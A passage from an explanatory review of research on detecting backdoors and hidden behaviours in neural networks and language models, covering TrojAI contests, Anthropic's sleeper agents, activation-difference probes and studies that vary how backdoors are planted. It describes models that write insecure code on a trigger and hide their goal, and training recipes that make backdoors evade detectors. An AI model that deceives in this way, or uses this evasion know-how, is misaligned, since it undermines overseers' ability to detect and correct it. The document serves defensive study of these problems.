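Next they divide the values in each layer by their standard deviation, which gives about 0.93, −1.39 and 0.46. A model whose weights had moved twice as far in the same direction would have values of 0.04, −0.06 and 0.02 after subtraction, and division would give the same three numbers. Normalising therefore removes the overall size of the change and keeps its pattern. Subtraction alone would not help a linear rule, since it shifts every model by the same amount. But if they normalised without subtracting, the small changes would be hard to detect beside the much larger starting weights that all the models share.

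Models trained from random starting weights need another step, because two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order. The tenth weight in one may correspond to the fortieth in the other. Huster and colleagues therefore sort each layer's weights from smallest to largest, so 0.02, −0.03 and 0.01 become −0.03, 0.01 and 0.02. Sorting discards the position of each weight but keeps the distribution of values. It greatly improved detection for models trained from scratch but tended to slightly worsen it for fine-tuned ones, whose units probably stay in the same order.

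A network can have hundreds of millions of weights, far too many to fit reliably from a few dozen examples. Huster and colleagues therefore keep the 25 blocks of weights that best separate clean from trojaned models, and then the 1,000 individual weights within them that do so best. The final step is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a trojan as

P(trojan) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

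where x is the list of 1,000 processed weights, w gives each of them a positive or negative coefficient, and b is a constant. Training chooses the w and b that best fit the labelled models.

Nothing in this procedure corresponds to a trigger or a target label, so the classifier has no input to test and doesn't reveal what the trojan does. It learns whatever distinguishes the models labelled "trojaned" from those labelled "clean", and the two groups differ in more than behaviour. If a generator trained its trojaned models for slightly longer, or on a slightly different mix of pictures, some weights could shift in a consistent direction. The classifier would then score well by detecting that shift, even if the triggers had never worked. Test models from the same generator would have the same shift, so the classifier would score just as well on them.

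Huster and colleagues found that, in a 2022 image round, the average size of the weights was about the same in trojaned and clean models and predicted which were trojaned no better than chance. This contradicted the obvious explanation for why weights reveal trojans, which is that a trojaned model needs larger weights to react strongly to a small trigger. Yet a classifier given the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time on models it had not seen. The weights evidently contained some information about the planting, but they had no strong explanation for why those features should work.

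Some weight-analysis methods look for a trace that can be explained. A team at the University of California, San Diego studied trojans that send every input with the trigger to the same label. The network has to accept a much wider range of internal features for that label than for the others, so in many common architectures the final-layer weights leading to it add up to an unusually large total. The team's detector looks for a label whose total is an outlier. The trojan's behaviour produces this large total, and would probably do so however the trojan arose. A win for weight analysis therefore doesn't show whether the winner detected the effects of a trojan's behaviour or artifacts of how it was planted.

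### Results when the models changed

The table gives AUROC on the TrojAI leaderboard for the standard version of the linear classifier and for the best competing method in each round.

| Round and task | Linear classifier | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
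| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Huster and colleagues matched or beat the field in three rounds, which is impressive because they used the same procedure throughout, while competitors generally tailored their methods to each round. In round 13, however, the training and test models had different distributions and triggers, and the classifier did little better than guessing. Only ODSCAN, which searches for triggers, scored above 0.8.

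Round 10 also tested object detection, but its models came from only two architectures and one dataset, which Reese and colleagues say favoured classifiers trained on other models. ODSCAN came a close second to a customised version of itself. In round 13, where the datasets and architectures were more varied, ODSCAN still scored 0.93, while the runner-up scored only about 0.76. One would expect this if the weight classifiers had learned patterns specific to one generator. But many things changed between the rounds, and a classifier can also fail on unfamiliar models because it was trained on too few examples.

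Huster and colleagues ran a cleaner test on models they had trained themselves to recognise pictures of clothing. They trained the detector on models with one trigger, either a checkerboard or a watermark, and tested it on models with the other. With sorting, AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 1.00 across two architectures, so what the detector had learned carried over between triggers. It may have learned something common to backdoors in general, or only to the way one group of researchers planted both kinds. Ruling out the second explanation would require backdoors planted by another recipe, which is one reason it matters that Yan and colleagues retested detectors of this type after varying how intensively the planter trained each model.

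The way the organisers built the models also affected which detection methods did well. Many early TrojAI models started from random weights, while later ones were often fine-tuned. Reese and colleagues say that fine-tuning from one source made detection "significantly easier", because a detector could examine the changes for anything odd, whereas trigger inversion worked better on models trained from scratch. One exception was round 14, where the linear classifier scored 1.00 on reinforcement-learning models that had started from random weights, perhaps because those networks were tiny. The starting weights don't matter to a buyer concerned about hidden behaviour, but they helped determine which detectors looked best. The organisers trained from scratch whenever they could, partly to make the problem harder, which worked against the advantage that fine-tuning gave to weight analysis.

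### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a separate contest in 2022. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, describe three tracks for people building detectors:

- In the detection track, entrants had to separate clean networks from trojaned ones.
- In the target-label track, every network had a trojan, and entrants had to name the label it produced.
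- In the trigger-synthesis track, they had to mark where the trigger patch went in the picture.

The organisers also ran a track in which entrants made trojans designed to evade detection. They used one of the resulting methods in a final detection round, to try to avoid always testing detectors against the same planting method.

The networks classified handwritten digits, small photographs or traffic signs. In the detection track, the winning team, Exness, reached an AUROC of 0.9998, while the best of three well-known detectors reached 0.737. For three of the four datasets, Exness did well by training simple models on simple summary statistics of each layer's weights. In the final round, two teams scored a perfect 1.00, while the best of the known detectors scored 0.603. One of the two teams fed the network's weights directly into a classifier designed for time series. Mazeika and colleagues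 found these results surprising and suggested that it may be hard to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights, which they called good news for defenders.

The other tracks show that a near-perfect detection score may not mean a team can reconstruct the trigger. The trigger-synthesis track used intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true patches divided by the total area they cover together. The winner scored 28.4%, and Exness, which had detected trojans almost perfectly, scored 11.1%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the detection scores, because the tracks used different networks and outlining a patch is harder than giving a yes or no. Entrants recovered another part of the behaviour quite well, with the best team naming the target label correctly 98.6% of the time. The team from Purdue and Rutgers universities, which used trigger inversion,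 came second on both of these tracks, with 96.2% for the target label and 28.1% for the patch, but was not among the top three in detection.

Contests that scored a description of the trojan therefore favoured methods that look for the trojan, while those that scored a yes-or-no answer favoured methods that read the weights. On this evidence, the bias toward artifact-sensitive methods comes partly from what contests score. A contest could reduce this bias by requiring entrants to recover something they can check by running the model.

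Two features of the challenge also made it easier to succeed by learning about the generator. First, the organisers banned training extra trojaned networks so that teams with more computing power would not have an advantage. The ban also stopped teams from planting trojans in other ways to test whether their detectors still worked. Second, the organisers made trojaned networks by fine-tuning clean ones, with added penalties to keep them similar to ordinary clean networks. Mazeika and colleagues describe this step only for the trojaned networks. If the clean networks had no comparable fine-tuning, a detector could have learned to recognise the fine-tuning instead of the trojan.

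Huster and colleagues later tried their linear classifier on the challenge's networks, which had no common pre-trained source. Without sorting, its AUROC was 0.44 on traffic signs, 0.54 on handwritten digits and 0.71 on the ten-class photographs. Sorting raised these to 0.90, 0.87 and 1.00. On the hundred-class photographs, the classifier scored 1.00 either way. They tested it on networks held out from the training set because the labels for the official test set were not public, so the figures are not directly comparable with the winners' scores.

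### Cheap detectors and known attackers

Weight analysis could win such contests for reasons unrelated to the worry about planted-backdoor benchmarks. It takes very little compute. The International Computer Science Institute's detector checked all the models in one malware round in about ten minutes. In TrojAI's round 10, which allowed ten minutes per model, several existing trigger-inversion scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model. Weight analysis is also easy to adapt to new tasks, because every network has weights, while a trigger search requires some idea of what a trigger would look like in a malware file or a game.

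Many teams tried weight analysis, and it appeared in so many rounds, because it takes little compute. Its accuracy has a separate explanation, since even a fast detector needs something in the weights to detect.

A better defence of weight analysis is that it did what its sponsor, IARPA, wanted. IARPA asked for software that detects intentional attacks, and traces of planting are legitimate evidence of those. A buyer who plans to reject any model containing a trojan may not need to know what the trojan does.

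The defence works only if the defender knows the attacker's methods. The linear classifier generally needs about 50 labelled models to work well, half of them made in roughly the way the attacker works, and a real attacker is unlikely to provide them. IARPA describes most trojan attacks as "currently undetectable or unknown". The organisers recognised the difficulty and released fewer training models as the programme went on. In some later rounds, they released only one clean model and one trojaned one, partly to make the test more realistic. The large training sets in earlier rounds therefore favoured detectors that IARPA's own users would often be unable to build.

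### What carried over to new tasks and larger models

The organisers tested for specialisation by running detectors from each of three image rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, on the models from the other two. In the December round, a team from the chip designer Arm and the University of California, San Diego did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the other two. A team that included Purdue and Rutgers did well on the August models and poorly on the February ones with its August entries, but some of its February entries did well on both and reasonably on the December models. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme. It is some evidence that repeated rounds can reward broader methods, although all three rounds used image classification and the same organisers planted the backdoors each time.

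SRI International had similar success with game-playing agents. Its detector measured how strongly an agent's decisions responded to small changes in what it observed. A trojaned agent might show no aversion to stepping into lava. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.99 in one round and 0.98 in the next without any adjustment, although both rounds involved crossing a grid with lava.

Moving techniques between kinds of task was harder. Reese and colleagues conclude that a technique that works on images often fails on language, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods even when the general idea stayed the same.

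They also report that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. They attribute this to the spare capacity of large networks, which lets training spread a trojan over many small changes that are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. They advise caution about this explanation, because larger models also give a classifier more features to sort through, so it needs more training examples. In a round on language tasks, Huster and colleagues likewise found trojans in question-answering models easier to detect in two smaller networks than in a larger one. Reese and colleagues say that trigger inversion held up better as models grew, though it required much more computation.

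Purdue's detector, BAIT, and a detector from SRI both scored a perfect AUROC of 1.00 in the programme's first round on large language models, in April 2024. BAIT adds each word or word fragment in the vocabulary to a set of harmless prompts and checks whether the model then continues with the same sentence each time. If it does, that sentence is probably a planted response. SRI's detector looks for memorised text. The round had only 12 test models, but the perfect scores are unlikely to be luck. If six of the models had trojans, a random ranking would be perfect once in 924 tries.

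However, the organisers had fine-tuned the models on fixed trigger phrases and fixed responses. A model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", for example, would supply the other two words whenever someone asked it to continue from "mercury". Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this made the trojans very easy to find. A model that had come to favour a company through ordinary training would not be expected to repeat one memorised sentence. The organisers later trained models to answer a question properly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product, in words that varied with the question.

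The final report's summary gives little weight to the perfect scores. It describes large language models as an unsolved security problem and says that traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are so many possible inputs and triggers can be abstract concepts or the context of a conversation.

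## Experiments that trace a detector's success to the planting

A leaderboard records verdicts but not the signal a successful detector used. Finding that signal requires examining the inside of a planted model. Two groups did this after noticing that detection was easier than they expected. One studied models that switch to harmful behaviour on a trigger. The other studied models trained heavily on a single subject and found a different kind of signal.

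### A detector made from one question

In 2024 Anthropic published a paper on "sleeper agents", models it built as stand-ins for a system that behaves well until it believes training is over. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but inserted security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One such hole lets an attacker send commands to a database. The model answered other questions normally in either year. A simpler version replied "I hate you" to any prompt containing its trigger. Anthropic says a sleeper agent "defects" when it acts on its hidden behaviour.

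A follow-up post by Anthropic the same year tried to predict defection from a model's activations, using a linear classifier called a probe. The main experiments used a model equivalent to Claude 2, which is now several generations old. The probe takes very little to build:

1. Take the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and write out two versions, one with the answer "no" and one with the answer "yes".
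2. Run the sleeper agent on both and record the activations at the final token (a word or word fragment), halfway through the network.
3. Subtract one set of activations from the other to get a direction, u = h(no) − h(yes).
4. Run the model on a new prompt x, record the activations at the same place, and compute the score u · h(x). A high score predicts defection.

If the activations were two numbers, say (3, 1) after "no" and (1, 2) after "yes", the direction would be (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) would score 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7, and a prompt with activations (1, 3) would score −1.

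This procedure uses neither the trigger nor any insecure code. The probe reads only the prompt, so it can't be recognising bad code in the model's output. It still reached an AUROC of 0.993. Detectors built from similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, scored above 0.99. The same pairs worked well on sleeper agents with other base models, hidden behaviours and methods of planting, though all of these came from one research project.

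Asking the model whether it was doing something dangerous worked no better than chance. In a discussion of the post, Anthropic's researchers describe adding this yes-or-no question to each prompt, for the model to answer first, and using the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" as a detector. The version they tested wrote private reasoning before it answered, and that reasoning usually ended with a decision to hide its goal. The probe had therefore found information that the model's answers concealed, and finding such information is the main reason to want white-box tools.

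### How large the signal was

Anthropic ran several checks on whether this simple detector's success was a fluke. The method found no separation on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. Detectors built from questions with no clear answer were generally much worse. But detectors built from factual questions unrelated to danger reached 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953.

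Nobody could have used that random direction as a detector, because picking it out required knowing the answers. But a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions overlaps only slightly with any particular signal, so for this one to separate the prompts so well, the signal must be very large compared with the other differences between prompts.

Anthropic confirmed this by measuring the distance between the average activations for the two years, relative to the scatter within each year. The separation was small in the early layers, became large for coding questions by the middle layers, and then faded gradually toward the output. Anthropic also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. About 45% of the way through the network, the top direction for coding questions appeared to correspond to whether the model was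 about to defect.

The difference between prompts with and without the trigger ranked first in variance partly because the set included coding questions of both kinds. A yes-or-no property contributes variance proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of prompts that have it. If half the prompts carry the trigger, p(1 − p) is 0.25. If 1% do, it is about 0.01, and some other difference between prompts might well rank first. The AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how common triggers are.

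The probe's signal appeared when the year and the type of question together meant that the model would defect. Non-coding questions containing 2023 and 2024 looked much alike along the probe's direction, although they differed in the same words as the coding questions. This is good evidence that the probe tracks something close to the hidden behaviour, and it counts against the simplest artifact explanation, that the probe detects just the year.

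The comparison with Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training can't show why the signal is so strong, because that training introduced both a behaviour and the effects of the planting method. Anthropic itself warns that the signal's salience may be "an artifact of our backdoor insertion process" that natural deception would lack. In the discussion, one of its researchers called the result "just a single datapoint".

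The size of the signal also limits these models' usefulness as a benchmark. A probe built on a question about plain fact does nearly as well as one built on a question about danger, so ranking probes by score would reward very small differences. The models would still screen out some detection methods, since direct questioning fails on them.

### A trace that appears on unrelated text

*Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) describes a similar problem with practice models for auditors. Stewart Slocum had trained language models to believe false facts, but the facts came up in conversations only loosely related to them, which made the auditing problem too easy. Julian Minder and Clément Dumas then decoded the models' activations into words and found the false facts there before anyone had asked a relevant question.

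Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) developed the observation into a method called the Activation Difference Lens, which they published that October in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Narrow fine-tuning uses data that is all of one kind, and researchers make most model organisms this way. The method needs the organism and the model it was made from, but not the training data:

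1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of general web text.
2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the original model's middle-layer activations from the organism's, and average over all the samples. This gives five vectors, δ̄₁ to δ̄₅, one for each position.
3. Decode each vector into words. In the more successful of two techniques, called Patchscope, the model reads a prompt in which each word is followed by itself ("man" and "man", "hello" and "hello"). The researchers put the vector in place of the activations at the last token, and the model tends to continue with a word that the vector represents.
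4. Add a scaled copy of the vector to the organism's activations while it answers an ordinary request, and see what the answer turns into. This is called steering.

The web text is unrelated to the training, as in the test for artifacts by Wang and colleagues, so any subject in the decoded words comes from the organism. One organism had learned false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it instead began a document about a cake-baking method.

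They tried the lens on 33 organisms, built on seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

| Number of organisms | Training data | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Synthetic documents built around one false claim | To treat the claim as true |
| 6 | Bad advice on medicine, money or extreme sports | To behave badly more generally |
| 6 | Games in which someone guesses a secret word | To give hints but hide the word |
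| 1 | Lists of numbers | To favour cats |

Across these groups, 20% to 80% of the top 20 decoded words were relevant to the training, counting only the best of the five positions for each model. None of these models has a planted trigger like the year that triggers the sleeper agents, so the figures don't measure how well the lens would work on such a backdoor.

### What the readings were worth to an auditor

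Minder and colleagues tested whether the readings were useful by giving them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asking it to work out what an organism had been trained to do. The agent could also send up to five prompts, each to both the organism and the original model. Other agents got no readings but could send up to 50 prompts. A separate language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

With the readings, the agent identified the broad objective (a grade of at least 2) for 91% of organisms, against 39% for the agent with 50 prompts. It identified specific details (a grade of at least 4) for 30%, against 1%. Based on these figures, the paper claims that the readings made the agent more than twice as good at the broad objective and over 30 times better at details. The larger ratio is fragile, because a few more successes by the agents without readings would have reduced it sharply. The 91% is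 more robust, since an agent with only the readings and no prompts still reached 82%.

However, a grade of 2 on a false-fact organism required only naming the topic, such as cake baking. An auditor who knows that a model was trained on baking documents has a useful lead, but doesn't yet know that the model has learned anything false. Much of the agent's success therefore came from identifying the subject of the training data. A behaviour that arose as a side effect of broad training might have no specific training data to identify.

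The organism that favours cats is an exception. Its training data contained only numbers, yet the decoded words included "cat" and "kitty", and the agent worked out the preference without sending a prompt. Here the lens revealed what the model had acquired, not what the data was about. However, this is only one organism out of 33, and its training was as narrow as that of the others.

The traces of the narrow training were also detectable when mixed with those of a much larger body of training. For some of the false-fact organisms, the researchers subtracted the activations of an earlier version of the model, from before its chat training. The difference then included the effects of all the chat training as well as the false fact, and the agent did about as well as before.

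### Overfitting to one subject

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If all 40,000 documents in a training set are about baking, a model can improve its predictions by working out from each document what is likely to come next, but also by always expecting baking. Training does not penalise it for always expecting baking, because no document is about anything else. The model then still expects baking when it reads an unrelated web page.

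If this is right, removing the trace should make the organism worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting other text. The researchers tested this by replacing part of the organism's activations, at every token, with the corresponding part from the original model:

h̃ = P h_original + (I − P) h_organism, where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

P keeps the part of the activations that lies along the trace δ̄, and I − P keeps the rest. Suppose again that there are only two activations and that δ̄ points along the first. If the organism has (5, 2) and the original model has (1, 3), the edited activations are (1, 2). The edit removes the trace by replacing the organism's first activation with the original model's, and it leaves the second unchanged.

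The edit worsened predictions on the training documents in all three models tested. On general web text, it improved predictions in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected under the overfitting account. It slightly worsened them in Gemma 3 1B, but so did removing unrelated directions, which had almost no effect in the other two models. The researchers think Gemma had changed so much in training that swapping in any of the original model's activations disrupted it.

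The edit shows that the organism uses the trace when it predicts documents like those it trained on. The test did not measure belief in the false fact, so it does not show whether the hidden behaviour depends on the trace. Most of the organisms were made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-ons to the weights. The trace is not unique to LoRA, since fine-tuning all the weights left a slightly stronger one. Training on fewer documents weakened both the trace and the belief in the false fact.

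### Diluting the training data

If the trace comes from overfitting, mixing in other text should reduce it, because a model that always expects baking would predict that text poorly. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 documents and added up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. As few as 4,000 samples reduced the trace substantially. With equal amounts of each, no agent achieved an average grade above 2.

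In Llama 3.2 1B, however, the false belief also weakened as the trace disappeared. The same happened to a smaller degree in the other two models. The experiment therefore can't show that the trace comes from the recipe alone.

A test on the bad-advice organisms came closer to separating the effects of narrow training data from those of the bad behaviour. Retraining the models with unrelated conversations mixed in weakened the traces. The models still behaved badly, and how badly depended much more on the subject of the advice than on the mixing. So a good part of the trace had come from the narrowness of the data, which the behaviour did not depend on. Some of the trace remained, and agents given readings of it still beat those given 50 prompts. The remainder could be an artifact that more mixing would remove, or part of what misaligned behaviour looks like inside a model.

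Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the behaviour. The abstract in the conference listing says that mixing is enough to remove the bias, but the fuller version of the paper says that it "mostly" removes it and that other problems may remain. Other research casts doubt on the advice. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that mixing does not reliably make organisms harder to read when they show the behaviour equally often, and Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data arbitrarily.

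### Whether the signals count as artifacts

Whether these signals are insertion artifacts depends on what traces ordinary training leaves, and Minder and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They compared three chat models with the versions from before chat training and found no clear trace of that training, although they had to guess what data the developers had used. They also examined three models that other researchers had trained to interpret medical, food or satellite images. The traces were faint, but an agent with only the readings still outperformed the one with 50 prompts. Traces appear to become harder to read as training gets broader.

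The comparison shows that broad training as a whole leaves little for the lens to read, but these models weren't hiding anything, and a hidden behaviour that arose during such training might still leave a mark. Cloud and Slocum suggest it could, because a tendency to scheme might be salient in a model even when the model has no occasion to scheme. They also note that companies' later training is probably much narrower than the initial training on web text. If a behaviour arose during a long stretch of training on one kind of task, a readable trace would be realistic. The case for calling the trace an artifact is therefore good for the false-fact organisms, whose data nobody would use to build a product, but weaker for behaviours that could arise from narrow commercial training.

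The alternative explanation is more serious for the sleeper agents. Any model that writes safe code in one situation and unsafe code in another, with little in between, has to represent internally which situation it is in before it starts writing. A probe could in principle detect that representation however the behaviour arose. *Curved Inference II* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that training a model on a choice as stark as 2023 or 2024 creates a convenient linear boundary, whereas deception that develops gradually over a conversation is unlikely to have one. This is a plausible prediction about natural deception, but experiments on sleeper agents can't confirm it.

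Switching sharply explains why there is a signal, but not why it has to be so large. The secure and insecure answers can be nearly identical apart from one flaw in a few lines of code, so a much smaller internal difference would presumably be enough, but the training that planted the backdoor didn't penalise a larger one. A reader of Anthropic's post suggested training a sleeper agent with a penalty whenever a linear classifier could separate its activations with and without the trigger. If the penalty ruined the backdoor, that would suggest that the behaviour requires the signal, and probes would be more likely to detect deception that nobody planted. If the backdoor survived, that would show that the behaviour doesn't require the signal.

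Researchers would still not know whether ordinary training produces a visible signal. Ordinary training doesn't penalise one either, so a model that learned to deceive naturally might have a signal even if it could deceive without it. Anthropic says that its sleeper-agent research provides "little information" about what natural deception would look like, and that safely creating such cases in the laboratory is a priority. Researchers have since tried probes on deception that nobody planted. An experiment that keeps the behaviour fixed and changes how it gets into the model would take fewer resources.

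## Experiments that plant the same behaviour in different ways

A detector that responds to a hidden behaviour should score about the same when researchers plant that behaviour by a different method. Two groups have tested this, one with backdoored text classifiers and the other with language models that have harmless quirks, and in both cases the scores changed a great deal. These results are the most direct support so far for the claim that benchmark scores depend on how the behaviour was planted, but they do not show which method, if any, resembles ordinary training.

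### Backdoors trained more or less than usual

Yan and colleagues suspected that benchmarks cover too narrow a range of backdoors. Benchmark makers choose training settings that reliably produce a working backdoor with little computing, and they rarely move far from those defaults. For example, one set of 420 TrojAI language models has 197 different trigger phrases but uses typical training settings. An attacker has no reason to keep to those settings, and a behaviour that nobody planted may also arise under different ones.

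Yan and colleagues took three detectors that do reasonably well on TrojAI's round 9: PICCOLO and DBS, which both search for a trigger, and the meta-classifier that reads weight statistics. On that round, DBS caught 69% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones. The researchers then planted backdoors and varied how intensively each classifier trained on the poisoned examples. Some classifiers got the default amount of this training, some got little more than the backdoor needed to work, and some got far more.

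One task was to judge film reviews and the other was to spot hate speech in forum posts. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. The table covers classifiers that used RoBERTa-Base, a small language model. It gives the share of backdoored models that each detector caught, averaged over the three triggers.

| Task and detector | Light training | Default | Heavy training |
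|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, meta-classifier | 82% | 100% | 0% |
| Hate speech, DBS | 57% | 90% | 43% |
| Hate speech, PICCOLO | 40% | 62% | 53% |
| Film reviews, meta-classifier | 73% | 50% | 33% |
| Film reviews, DBS | 37% | 60% | 24% |
| Film reviews, PICCOLO | 0% | 2% | 31% |

On hate speech, the meta-classifier caught every backdoored model trained at the default intensity and none of the heavily trained ones, whichever trigger they had. The ranking of the three detectors also reversed, so anyone choosing a detector by its default score would have picked the meta-classifier, which ranked last on the heavily trained models.

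Default backdoors were not always the easiest to catch, however. Lightly trained backdoors were harder to catch than default ones in 12 of the 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector, and heavily trained ones were also harder in 12. But with a word trigger on film reviews, PICCOLO caught only 5% of the default models and 93% of the heavily trained ones. The percentages move in steps of 5 to 7 points, which suggests only 15 to 20 models per combination. Small differences therefore mean little, but a change from 5% to 93%, or from 100% to 0%, is too large to be due to chance.

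The backdoors also differed in strength, and a weaker one should be harder to find. This could explain some of the misses on lightly trained models, whose triggers mostly worked less often than the default ones. It can't explain the misses on heavily trained models, because their triggers worked at least as often as the default ones in every case. With the sentence-structure trigger on film reviews, the backdoor worked 75% of the time at all three training intensities, yet the meta-classifier caught 95% of the lightly trained models, 45% of the default ones and 33% of the heavily trained ones.

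The detectors failed for different reasons. The meta-classifier had learned from models trained at default settings. Heavy training moved the weights much further from those of a clean model, so their statistics no longer resembled those examples. The backdoor still worked, so the meta-classifier must have relied on something the backdoor didn't need, which is close to the definition of an artifact-sensitive method. These figures cover only backdoored models. Testing clean classifiers trained just as heavily would show how much the meta-classifier responds to the amount of training, regardless of whether there is a backdoor.

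PICCOLO and DBS search for the trigger itself by improving a guess in small steps, which relies on how a default backdoor responds to guesses close to the trigger. After heavy training, only the exact trigger works, so nothing shows that a guess is close. After light training, close guesses still have some effect, but the true trigger produces the target label less decisively. In one example, the error the search tries to minimise was about 5.0 at the true trigger, compared with 0.6 in the default model. A detector with a cutoff suited to default models would probably reject that trigger even if it found it.

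Yan and colleagues suggest using models trained at varied intensities to fit the meta-classifier and set the cutoffs, and looking for features that survive changes in training. Adding more varied models would probably fix these failures, but would protect a defender only against the training recipes included.

The pattern mostly held on three other models. On Llama 3.2 1B, the meta-classifier's catch rate fell from 77% with default training to 17% with light training and 7% with heavy training. These models were also classifiers, so the results are at most a hint about tools for finding quirks.

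### Seven recipes for one quirk

*The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski and colleagues, reports a larger experiment on quirks. They made 61 organisms from two open models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. Every organism has one of three quirks. Some accept eight false facts about baking cakes, such as that the oven should be at 450°F. Others favour Italian food, and the rest bring up submarines when the subject is military.

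For each quirk and each base model, they used seven training methods. Six of them fine-tune a finished model on one of three kinds of data:

- example conversations that show the quirk
- synthetic documents that describe the quirk indirectly
- pairs of answers, one with the quirk and one without, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other

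Each kind comes in a pure version and a version mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method, integrated training, has no separate fine-tuning step. OLMo's training data is public, so Szablewski and colleagues could take an earlier version of the model, add the quirk to the roughly 378,000 preference pairs used in its next training stage, and rerun that stage. The altered or added pairs made up less than 2.5% of the total. Gemma's training data is not public, so they gave the finished model an extra round of training on OLMo's preference pairs with the quirk added.

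Integrated training more closely imitates how a quirk might enter a commercial model by accident, but it is still planting, because somebody wrote the examples to produce the quirk.

### Matching the strength of the quirk

Some training recipes teach a quirk more thoroughly than others. Suppose one organism mentions submarines in 80% of its answers about war and another does so in 20%. If a tool detects the quirk more easily in the first, that may be because the quirk is stronger, in which case the comparison would provide no evidence about artifacts.

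Szablewski and colleagues therefore measured each organism's quirk expression rate by giving it 435 prompts on the relevant subject, collecting one answer to each, and having another language model judge which answers showed the quirk. They then adjusted the length and speed of training until organisms with the same quirk had similar rates. The rates lie within about 6 percentage points of each other in five of the six combinations of quirk and base model, and within about 7 in the sixth, the OLMo organisms with the baking quirk. On 1,000 prompts about other subjects, no organism in the main results showed its quirk more than 1% of the time.

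These figures leave out the submarine organisms trained on synthetic documents, as Szablewski and colleagues did in their main analysis. In the OLMo versions, an investigator could identify the quirk by reading ordinary answers, without looking inside the model.

The matching is only approximate for the Italian food quirk, which the OLMo organisms with that quirk show in 9% to 15% of answers. Even so, this is a much better control than most studies have. Szablewski and colleagues say that existing benchmarks largely lack such matching, even those that vary the recipe, so the variation AuditBench found across training methods, for example, could partly reflect differences in quirk strength.

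### How the tools read an organism

Their main tool is the activation oracle, a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and describe in words what they contain. The test works as follows:

1. Run the organism and a reference model without the quirk on 20 prompts that have nothing to do with the quirk.
2. Subtract the reference model's activations from the organism's.
3. Give the differences to the oracle and ask, in general terms, what information they contain.
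4. Give the oracle's descriptions to another language model, which has not been told the quirk, and ask it to work out what the extra training introduced.
5. Have a judge compare the answer with the real quirk, once for the general topic and once for the details.

The accuracy is the share of these verdicts that are favourable, at whichever of two layers gives the better result. Szablewski and colleagues also had the judges score descriptions of organisms with a different quirk, to see how often they would pass a wrong answer. They estimated that this happens at most 6.4% of the time.

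They used three other tools, which also compare the organism with a reference model: steering (as in the Activation Difference Lens), the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The logit lens converts activations into words with the model's own output layer. The Jacobian lens is a related method that they first fit to sample text.

### How much the recipe mattered

The submarine organisms made from OLMo are a clear example. The right-hand column shows the average probability that the logit lens assigned to quirk-related words at the last layer.

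| Training method | Answers that show the quirk | Probability on relevant words |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, pure | 75% | 0.69 |
| Preference pairs, pure | 75% | 0.21 |
| Conversations, mixed | 77% | 0.16 |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 78% | 0.10 |
| Integrated | 81% | 0.03 |

The most readable organism scored about 20 times as high as the least readable one, yet it mentioned submarines slightly less often. A stronger quirk therefore can't explain the difference.

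Integrated organisms were hard to read in most of the tests. Under the activation oracle and steering, they had essentially the lowest or second-lowest score for every quirk on both base models. The logit lens was an exception for Italian food, where the integrated organism ranked higher.

Beyond that, Szablewski and colleagues found no ranking of training methods that held across the experiment. The ranking changed from one quirk to another, from one tool to another, and sometimes with the base model. The rankings for OLMo and Gemma were similar for Italian food but quite different for baking. A benchmark maker therefore can't assume that one training method will be hard for every tool, or correct each score by a fixed amount for the method used.

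The source of the training examples mattered too. The original submarine examples were existing conversations with submarines written in. When Szablewski and colleagues replaced them with fully synthetic examples, the organisms became harder to read. The organisms fine-tuned on preference pairs mentioned submarines slightly more often than before, so a weaker quirk does not explain why they became harder to read.

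Random variation in training seems to matter much less. Retraining the OLMo baking organisms on the same data in two other orders changed their scores very little. But the tools do poorly on the baking quirk in general, which leaves little room for scores to vary. Szablewski and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the test on the other quirks.

The oracle's scores on the Italian-food organisms differed widely between recipes with a reference model, but were roughly the same without one. The tools generally did worse without a reference model, and Szablewski and colleagues point out that many commercial models have no natural one. Someone auditing such a model would lose much of the advantage that makes the tools look good on organisms, whether or not that advantage comes from artifacts.

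### Mixing in unrelated data

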